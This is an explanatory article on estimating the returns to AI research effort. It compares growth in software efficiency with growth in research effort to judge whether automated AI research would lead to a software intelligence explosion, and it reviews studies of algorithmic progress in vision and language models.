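# Estimating the returns to AI research effort from past growth in software quality and researcher numbers

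## The question and the basic terms

The returns to AI research effort measure how much AI software improves when more work goes into improving it. Economists have estimated similar returns for crop yields, computer hardware, medicine and whole economies, because such returns help to set an economy's long-run growth rate. Unlike a better crop variety, a better AI system can help to build its successor. The returns therefore also help to predict whether progress would speed up or fade if AI systems did all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

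AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. Developers get more computing power, or compute, to train and run models by buying more chips or better ones. Software here means everything apart from the chips: the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the choice of data, and the scaffolding (the code around a trained model that lets it use tools or do a job in several steps). A *software intelligence explosion* is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed.

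Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) singles out this case for two reasons. New software needs no factory, so dangerous abilities could appear before safeguards were ready. Also, most proposals for governing AI work through hardware, for example by tracking chips or by requiring safety tests for models trained above a certain amount of compute. These measures would be less effective if software improved rapidly on chips that companies already own. The fixed stock of chips is a simplifying assumption. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, which makes acceleration easier to reach, so AI progress as a whole might accelerate even if software improvements alone could not make it do so.

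### Two opposing forces

Better software makes research labour more plentiful. If a new method halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so later improvements are harder to find.

Forethought gives the example of an imaginary laboratory that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third doubling comes sooner still. Progress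 neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Speeds up |

Research gets harder in every row, including the last, so an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Whether one happens depends on how fast they get harder.

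In the last row, each interval is a quarter shorter than the one before, and together they add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. No real system would reach that point, because physical limits would slow progress at some stage, though perhaps a distant one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allows for another 6 to 16 factors of ten in efficiency after full automation.

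The imaginary laboratory leaves out two things, with opposite effects on the result. Its AI researchers come to need less compute to run but never become more capable, whereas real software improvements also let models do things they could not do before, so the example understates the case for an explosion. Its researchers also make progress by thought alone. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that real progress probably depends on experiments too. If those experiments keep needing as much compute as before, a model without them overstates the case for an explosion. Epoch AI uses the analyst Ajeya Cotra's terms for the possible outcomes: "foom" if progress accelerates and "fizzle" if it slows.

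### Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Progress does not necessarily keep accelerating once AI does all the research. AI does all the research in every row of the table, yet progress slows down in the first row.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ideas that other writers tend to conflate. It defines AI research as automatable when AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. Companies might still employ people at that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Forethought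 uses the term more broadly, for very rapid and accelerating progress that ends in significantly superhuman AI.

Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. Progress in a fully automated laboratory may still slow down. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour constant, but not necessarily at zero, so a strong enough feedback loop could accelerate progress while people still did part of the work.

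The popular phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't help much with these distinctions because people use it differently. In a note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors observe that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for development that needs no people.

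Full automation would still bring a jump in the speed of progress, whatever happened afterwards. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a leading model can then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. It estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and its ballpark guess is that this would shorten to every month or two after full automation. The copies might be inefficient at first. If a system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Either way, automation would increase the amount of research labour as soon as it arrived. Whether progress kept accelerating from there would depend on the two forces.

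A fizzle can still be fast. In one case from Forethought, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement in the best systems from software, hardware and spending combined. In its example of an explosion, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so after a first doubling of one month, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days.

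### Why the past holds evidence

No laboratory has yet run its research without people, so nobody can measure how long software quality takes to double when AI improves it on its own. But AI software has improved for years while the number of people working on it has grown, and comparing the two rates gives evidence of how quickly the work gets harder.

Suppose software efficiency doubles every year in two fields, but the number of researchers doubles each year in the first and grows by only 10% in the second. The first field's problems must be getting harder quickly, since it needs twice as many people each year to keep the same pace, while diminishing returns in the second must be mild. If AI researchers then replaced the people in both fields, and their number rose in step with software efficiency, it would double within a year. That would only keep progress steady in the first field,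 but it would accelerate progress in the second, where a 10% rise would have been enough to keep it steady.

This inference depends on the assumption that AI research runs into the same diminishing returns as human research. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into a single quantity of research effort, which lets them use records of human research to estimate what AI labour would achieve.

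### Four terms and a unit

*Software efficiency*, written A, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If developers can reach last year's performance with half of last year's compute, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. The training time needed to match it at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on this measure.

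The compute in this definition may be training compute, used to create a model, or inference compute, used to run it. The two may fall at different rates. Inference compute is the relevant kind for the imaginary laboratory, because its chips can run more researchers only if each one needs less compute. Most of the historical studies that Forethought collects measured training compute, so anyone who applies them to the feedback loop has to account for the difference.

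*Research effort*, written R, is the combined input to AI research. Some estimates count only researchers, while others also include compute, mainly the *experiment compute* that laboratories use for trial training runs and tests.

*Returns to research effort*, written r, is the number of doublings of software efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort yields. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, not just the current year's. In the slow version of the imaginary laboratory, the running total of papers eventually triples with each doubling of efficiency, so one doubling of the total yields about 0.63 of a doubling in efficiency, and r is about 0.63. In the fast version, the total eventually grows by only half with each doubling of efficiency, so r is about 1.7. The dividing line between the slow and fast cases is an r of 1.

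Growth rates are easiest to compare in *log points per year*, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Software efficiency that triples each year has a growth factor of 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so it grows at 1.10 log points per year. Doubling every year is 0.69 log points per year, and doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year, is 1.39. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate, so efficiency growing at 1.10 log points per year doubles in 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months.

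Growth in software efficiency and research effort should be compared in log points, because the ratio of their percentage increases depends on the length of the period. If software efficiency triples each year while research effort grows by half, the increases over one year are 200% and 50%, a ratio of 4. Over two years of the same steady growth, they are 800% and 125%, a ratio of 6.4. In log points, the increases are 1.10 and 0.41 over one year and 2.20 and 0.81 over two years, and the ratio is 2.7 in both cases. This means that software efficiency doubles 2.7 times each time research effort doubles.

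### Where the approach comes from

The idea of machines that improve themselves without limit goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument does not account for the work becoming harder. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion may not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may hold back further improvement.

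*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) disputed models in which a larger research workforce made an economy grow faster, a prediction that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted. In Jones's revised model, the long-run growth rate depends on factors such as population growth. A later paper by Jones explains that income per person depends on the number of researchers, so the growth rate of income per person depends on the growth rate of the number of researchers. Estimates for AI therefore compare one growth rate with another instead of starting from headcounts. They also take from Jones the *idea production function*, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the current level of technology.

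Cunningham and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones with founding the economic study of the feedback loop. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, then studied how fast AI improves as it nears and passes human level. In his framework, capabilities rise continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms. Epoch AI coded the model, ran its simulations, and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can enter their own parameters.

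In 2024 Epoch AI published estimates of r for computer chess and four other kinds of software, some with central values above 1 and others below. Forethought drew on these estimates in 2025 and concluded that r is probably above 1 for AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that accounting for scarce compute brought the estimate below 1, and called for experiments to test the assumptions behind all such estimates. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

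## How two growth rates give a threshold

In the imaginary laboratory, each doubling of software efficiency cost a known number of papers. Nobody has such a count for real research, so economists describe the process with an idea production function. Most models of the AI feedback loop use the form that Jones introduced in 1995 for whole economies:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, written g_A:

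g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

### The two exponents

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which covered many earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

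The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given amount of research can produce. If β is 0, research doesn't get harder as efficiency rises. In the imaginary laboratory, λ was 1, and β was about 1.6 in the version that slowed down and 0.6 in the version that sped up.

"Harder" applies to percentage improvements. Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that improvements of a fixed absolute size can get easier at the same time, which happens when β is between 0 and 1. Adding a thousand transistors to a computer chip is much easier now than it was in 1971, but increasing the number by 10% takes more work. Absolute improvements get harder too only when β is above 1.

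The growth models that Jones disputed in 1995 effectively set β to 0, so a one-off doubling of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. If β is above 0, the doubling raises the growth rate only temporarily, because research gets harder as technology advances. Technology still ends up at a higher level, but research effort must keep growing for technology to grow at a constant rate.

### From the equation to a ratio

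Measuring λ and β separately takes detailed data, but their ratio takes much less. The first step is to take the logarithm of both sides of the equation for g_A:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

The next is to ask how each term changes over time. The constant drops out. The rate of change of ln R is the growth rate of research effort, g_R, and the rate of change of ln A is g_A:

d ln g_A/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

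The left side is the rate at which growth itself speeds up or slows down. Growth in research effort pushes it up, and the increasing difficulty of the work pushes it down. Under balanced growth, software efficiency grows at a constant rate, so the left side is zero and the two forces cancel:

g_A / g_R = λ / β = r

Estimating r therefore requires only the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort over the same period.

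The equation also gives a reason to look for balanced growth, since software growth moves towards its balanced rate from above or below. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2, and research effort grows at 0.4 log points per year. Software efficiency should then grow at 0.8. If it is growing at 1.0, the right side of the equation is 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1, so the growth rate falls by about 10% a year. If it is growing at 0.6, the right side is +0.1 and growth speeds up. Until growth reaches 0.8, the simple ratio overstates r if software growth is slowing and understates r if it is speeding up.

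This r is also the number of times software efficiency, A, doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once research effort has grown exponentially for long enough, the cumulative total grows at the same rate as the yearly amount, so A doubles r times for each doubling of either one.

Erdil and colleagues call this the "naive" method and expect only rough estimates from it. They prefer statistical models that use every change in the data, though few fields have enough data for them. They also say that the measure of A should be one that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. An analyst would first have to convert a score that rises by the same number of points each year, perhaps by taking its exponential.

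### When AI supplies the research effort

In Jones's model of the economy, the number of researchers grows because the population does. That growth comes from outside the equation, and r only multiplies it. If the number of researchers grew by 1% a year, technology would grow by no more than 5% a year even if r were 5.

Full automation would bring the growth of research effort inside the equation. Epoch AI takes the simplest case, in which research effort equals the stock of compute multiplied by A. If the stock of chips is fixed, R is then proportional to A and grows at the same rate. A here means inference efficiency. Since g_R now equals g_A, the equation for changes in growth becomes:

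d ln g_A/dt = (λ − β) g_A

Everything depends on whether λ is larger than β, or in other words on whether r is above 1.

- If r is above 1, the right side is positive and growth accelerates.
- If r is exactly 1, the right side is zero and software efficiency grows exponentially.
- If r is below 1, the right side is negative and growth fades.

Software efficiency keeps rising even as its growth rate falls. With λ at 1 and r at 0.8, efficiency eventually rises as the fourth power of the time since automation, so it becomes 16 times higher whenever that time doubles. But each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

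Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up elasticities. A 1% rise in A changes the speed of improvement, dA/dt, by 1 − β percent directly and by λ percent through the AI research labour it adds. If the total is more than 1%, the speed of improvement rises faster than A does, and growth accelerates. This happens exactly when λ is larger than β. Without the added labour, the total would be below 1% whenever β is above 0. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies have found β above 0 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and in software. Past software progress would therefore have slowed if research effort had stopped growing.

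As long as λ and β stay constant, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is also the condition for an explosion to infinity in finite time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same equivalence in a more detailed model. If the exponents change, an acceleration could begin and then end before reaching infinity. Cunningham and colleagues expect that they might change, for example if data or human labour became a bottleneck.

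### How quickly growth changes

Two laboratories with the same r can accelerate at very different speeds, because the speed also depends on λ. When R is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Since β equals λ/r, each doubling takes

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. If this factor is f and the first doubling takes one unit of time, the whole series takes 1 + f + f² + ... units. When f is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − f), even though the series has infinitely many terms. This is the time to the model's singularity, the moment at which A becomes infinite.

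| λ | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time to the singularity, in units of the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.89 | About 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | About 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.19 | No singularity |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.94 | About 18 |

If the first doubling takes two months, the singularity comes after about 18 months in the first row, 7 months in the second and three years in the last. The first and last rows have the same r and differ only in the amount of duplicated work. With λ at 0.5, r would have to be 1.5 to match the pace of the first row.

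If growth was balanced, an analyst cannot tell these cases apart from past growth rates. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.83 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.42 both give an r of 1.2, and both would have produced the same steady growth. To tell them apart, an analyst needs a period in which research effort rose unevenly, to see how strongly progress responded. Even then, the data may not be good enough. Erdil and colleagues report that adding a measure of research effort often fails to improve the equation's fit significantly, so analysts cannot rule out a λ of zero. When research effort and technology both rise smoothly, almost any other rising series would fit about as well as research effort does.

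The length of the first doubling is a separate unknown, which depends on λ and on how much research effort automation adds at the start. A hundredfold increase in effort makes progress a hundred times faster if λ is 1, but only ten times faster if λ is 0.5. An estimate of r therefore gives little information about the jump in speed when automation arrives, although it indicates what would happen afterwards.

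A small error in r that moves the estimate across 1 changes the theoretical outcome completely, but it makes only a modest difference to the next twenty doublings of efficiency. With λ at 1, for example, growth accelerates without limit if r is 1.05 and fades if r is 0.95. Yet over the first million-fold improvement in efficiency, which is about twenty doublings, the doubling time only halves in the first case and roughly doubles in the second.

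Real limits would stop progress before the singularity, since infinite efficiency would mean reaching a fixed level of performance with no compute. Suppose the limit is 6 orders of magnitude (the low end of Forethought's range), or about 20 doublings, and the first doubling takes two months. With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, software would reach the limit after about 90% of the time to the singularity, and the last doubling would take about a week.

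With r at 2, the last doubling before the limit would take about two hours. Researchers would have to design, test and adopt a twofold improvement in that time, but a single trial training run can take longer. The assumption of constant exponents would probably fail well before that point. The equation is more useful for judging whether progress speeds up over the first several doublings than for predicting how it ends.

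### Computer chips and the whole economy

The best-known use of the method, which is outside AI, is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with technical progress in various industries, products and firms. It treats growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth each one produces. In every case it examined, research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply.

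To measure research effort, they divide research spending by researchers' wages. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, and it prevents a rise in pay from looking like a rise in effort. The OECD explains that the result is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. Erdil and colleagues also note, citing a 2023 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, that the researchers who join a growing field may be less productive than the average. If so, true research effort grew more slowly than measured, and the true r is higher than estimated.

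Chip density is the clearest case. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Jones gives this as growth of 35% a year in log points, which is an increase of about 41% from one year to the next. Growth stayed close to that rate for decades, but by the end of that period a doubling required more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

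An 18-fold increase is 2.89 log points. The record covers a little over forty years, so research effort grew at roughly 0.07 log points per year. Dividing 0.35 by 0.07 gives an r of about 5. This matches Jones's estimate of about 0.2 for β, since r is 1/β when λ is 1. He also calculates that if ideas had not been getting harder to find (β = 0), growth in chip density would have sped up 18-fold along with research effort.

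The figure for the United States economy is much lower. Here A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth has held steady or declined while research effort has risen considerably. Assuming a λ of 1, Jones puts β at about 3, which makes r about a third. Epoch AI takes a value of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' paper and gets 0.25 when it repeats the analysis. At 0.32, doubling research effort raises productivity by 25%.

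The economy-wide estimate is less certain than the one for chips because total factor productivity has to be inferred from a model of the economy, whereas transistors can be counted directly. Erdil and colleagues give an example of how much the model matters. If part of the growth in productivity came from putting people and resources to better use, ideas grew more slowly than the raw figure suggests, and the estimate of r falls. Jones thinks this happened in the United States.

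The choice of cases may also affect the overall findings. Bloom and colleagues could only study technologies for which they could match progress with the research behind it. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not assemble a series covering all the research that contributed to it, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Their results show that diminishing returns are common, but not how large r should be in a field they did not study.

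The size of r depends on the unit of A, so we also can't conclude that research on chips is fifteen times as productive as research in general. If engineers measured progress by the number of transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, the growth rate would be half as large, and so would r. As Tadepalli puts it, the level of technology has no natural units. An r of 1 is a threshold only if we measure A so that doubling it doubles the supply of research effort.

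This also explains why an r of about 5 did not cause an explosion in chip technology. Engineers did the research, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers. Companies had to hire them, and their number grew far more slowly than chip density. Engineers did use computers to design better chips, but the estimate already includes that help because it made each engineer more productive. If companies had kept research effort at its early-1970s level, progress would have slowed until density took about 36 years to double instead of two.

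Suppose instead that research effort had risen in proportion to chip density, starting from a doubling time of two years. With λ at 1 and r at 5, each doubling would have taken 57% as long as the one before, and the model would have reached its singularity in less than five years.

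## Measuring how fast AI software improves

The numerator of the ratio is the growth rate of software efficiency. No laboratory publishes a running record of it, so analysts infer it from released models. They can track the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, or measure total progress and subtract the part due to extra compute. Published estimates range from about 9% a year to tenfold a year, largely because analysts count different things as software progress.

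### Holding performance fixed

The fixed-performance method follows from the definition of A. The analyst chooses a task and a score, finds the least compute that reached the score in each year, and plots the natural logarithm of that compute against time. The rate at which the line falls is the growth rate of A. If the compute needed falls from 1,000 units to 125 over three years, it has halved each year on average, so A has grown at 0.69 log points per year. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, which gives a growth rate of 0.94 log points per year.

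Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI used this method on image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt popular open-source models and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, on the standard ImageNet test. The computation needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months (0.52 log points per year). They suggested that if efficiency doubled only every five years (0.14 log points per year), people could conclude that algorithmic progress had slowed.

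### Crediting software with the remainder

Few language models from different years reach the same score, because developers tend to enlarge a model, train it on more text and improve its design together. The residual method works with whatever models exist. The analyst estimates how much the growth in compute should have raised performance, and attributes the rest of the improvement to software.

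Suppose that ten times as much training compute, with unchanged software, raises a test score by 10 points. In one year compute grows fivefold, which should add 7 points, but the best score rises by 12. The other 5 points are attributed to software. Gaining them through compute alone would have taken another 3.2-fold increase, so A has grown by a factor of 3.2.

Any input the analyst leaves out ends up in the estimate of software improvement, and so does any error in the compute figures. Economists face the same problem with total factor productivity, which they calculate in much the same way.

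In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) combined the two methods. They fitted an equation for how ImageNet performance depends on compute, data and algorithms, and used it to estimate that the compute requirement halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a fall of 0.92 log points per year, with a range of 0.33 to 2.08. The central estimate is much faster than OpenAI's, but the interval includes OpenAI's figure.

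Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and its training data:

L = a / N_eff^p + b / D_eff^q

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. N_eff is the effective number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D_eff is the effective amount of training text. Each equals the real quantity, N or D, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of A. If software made parameters 0.4 log points more effective each year and data 0.6, A would grow by 1.0 log points a year.

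On this basis, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a rate of 0.99 log points per year, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.85. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Together, the ten that best predicted results for models left out of the fit gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

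The result depends on a residual, although it takes the form of a fixed-performance estimate, because the equation assigns to the date whatever size and data do not explain. Size and data grew together over time, so the effects of size, data and date are hard to separate. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues warn that they never observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. When they dropped every model built on the Transformer, the network design that now dominates the field, the central estimate hardly changed but was no longer statistically significant.

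All three studies are now dated. They measured progress in image classifiers or in the initial training of language models, using data that end in 2023 or earlier.

### The falling price of running a model

A newer paper, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), uses the prices charged for models to estimate inference compute, the computation needed to run them. It combines old price lists from the Internet Archive with records of how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model read and wrote while taking a test. Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of one run of the test. The data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

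They then fitted a line in which the logarithm of the cost depends on the score and the date. The effect of the date is the yearly fall in cost for a given score. To get from price to software efficiency, they made some adjustments:

- They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.
- They looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of the hardware.
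- They divided the result by the yearly fall in hardware costs.

For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment, the gain was 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. In log points, the gain was 1.17 a year, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.91. The central figure for a competition mathematics test was almost the same, at 3.28-fold.

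The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite refers to a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. An improvement of that size would lower costs by only 23% a year, and the software gain would then be about 3.5-fold. The difference is small compared with the interval.

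The choice of models matters far more. The estimate uses 35 data points. With all 72 open-weight data points, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware costs are assumed to have fallen faster than that, so the adjusted figure is 0.85-fold, which would imply that models came to need slightly more computation for the same score. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers design many models for other purposes, such as speed. This is a good reason to prefer the selected models, since a laboratory that wanted cheap AI researchers would run the cheapest adequate model. But the selection rule also removes late, expensive models, which favours finding a steep decline in price.

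The rate also depends on the score, so a single yearly figure for A leaves out some variation. Across open and closed models together, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest, perhaps because developers work hardest on making the newest abilities cheap.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known figures: a halving every 8 months from Epoch AI, every 7½ months from the price data, and every 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch AI's figure is for initial training and the price figure is for inference, and these need not improve at the same speed. Developers can also use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run, which would show up in the price data as better software.

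### Retraining old designs

None of these studies shows which inventions produced the gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by comparing models trained with old and new methods. They had reason to doubt the 22,000-fold figure because Whitfill had argued in a 2025 note that progress could be an order of magnitude smaller after correcting for the tendency of models with the most compute to also have the best algorithms.

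One study started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding word order made training 44% more efficient, and a newer activation function (the formula that each unit in the network applies to its input) made it 17% more efficient. New schedules for adjusting the speed of learning changed efficiency by less than 5%. Papers that introduced an improvement generally claimed larger gains from it than later comparisons found.

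The gains also didn't multiply. If they had, four of these improvements together would have made the model 3.55 times as efficient, but replacing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping it in exaggerates how much better the new engine is. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore overestimate A.

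At this small scale, everything they tested gave a combined 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. Adding other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold. Ho's figure was still almost 300 times larger.

Larger models explain most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and early Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the avoidable part of the loss, above a floor that no model could beat, falls as a power of training compute, C. It is proportional to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.089 for the Transformer. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^1.33 to match a Transformer trained with C, so the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles each time compute rises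 tenfold.

The other change that depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. Under the rule of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), a developer with ten times the compute would make the network 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the "Chinchilla" rule of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the developer would make the network about 2.8 times as large and use about 3.5 times as much text. At the scale of 2023's models, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Ho and colleagues had calculated a factor of 2 to 4.

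An earlier version of the analysis put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold, of which about 2,700-fold came from changes that pay off fully only at large scale. The revised total is 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the gain in logarithms | Log points per year over 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% | 0.53 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% | 0.12 |
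| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% | 0.09 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% | 0.74 |

In both versions, about a 2.6-fold improvement is independent of scale. This is one doubling every eight years, slower than the rate Hernandez and Brown proposed as a warning sign.

The total gain is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest experimental models had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 scale involves roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the experiments. The total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger, even with the curves made to match the measured loss at one point. Over 11 years, those totals equal 0.56 and 0.95 log points per year, so the yearly rate is less uncertain than the total suggests.

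Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new but train the same design of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. Part of what past studies recorded as software progress was growth in compute that made an existing invention more valuable, and that part might not continue if the stock of chips stopped growing.

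This doesn't make 0.09 the best estimate of past software progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with different datasets, and their 2.6-fold gain leaves out improvements in data and tokens. If the 3-fold and 1.6-fold gains they take from other papers are also independent of scale, including them would bring the scale-independent gain to about 12.5-fold, or 0.23 log points per year. The Transformer was also a real invention, although its full value appeared only later.

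### Better data

A model trained on cleaner text can reach the same loss with less compute. Ho and colleagues could not distinguish this from an improvement in how well algorithms use data, and their estimate includes both. Better data counts as better software if software means everything apart from the chips. But *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all progress not explained by more compute.

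*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the contributions of better data and better models by combining training recipes and datasets of different ages. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, which has a newer optimiser, activation function and other components. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on far more of the web, and its creators selected pages with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model. Patel and Han write that, on a naive interpretation, most AI progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, and all the work on models in that period mattered much less.

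This fits the retraining experiments. Developers had adopted the Transformer by 2019, and Gundlach and colleagues found that four later refinements of it combined gained only 1.33-fold. For data, they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, while the best new one achieved a tenfold gain, according to its creators. The size of the data effect depends on the test, because a dataset that resembles the test text will lower the loss on that text more than it improves the model in general.

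In mid-2025 Beren saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more to AI progress than they had in 2022–2024. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, had begun to work well, and DeepSeek and Google had adopted larger changes to network design. But the gains from reinforcement learning are partly due to better data, because the method only works on a model that already succeeds some of the time, and better data helped produce such models.

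The source of the gains also affects what should count as research effort. If A includes improvements from better data, research effort should include the people and compute that produced the data.

### Estimates of all software gains

Studies of initial training don't measure the effect of anything developers do to a model afterwards. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that this change helped about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, although reasoning models also cost much more to run.

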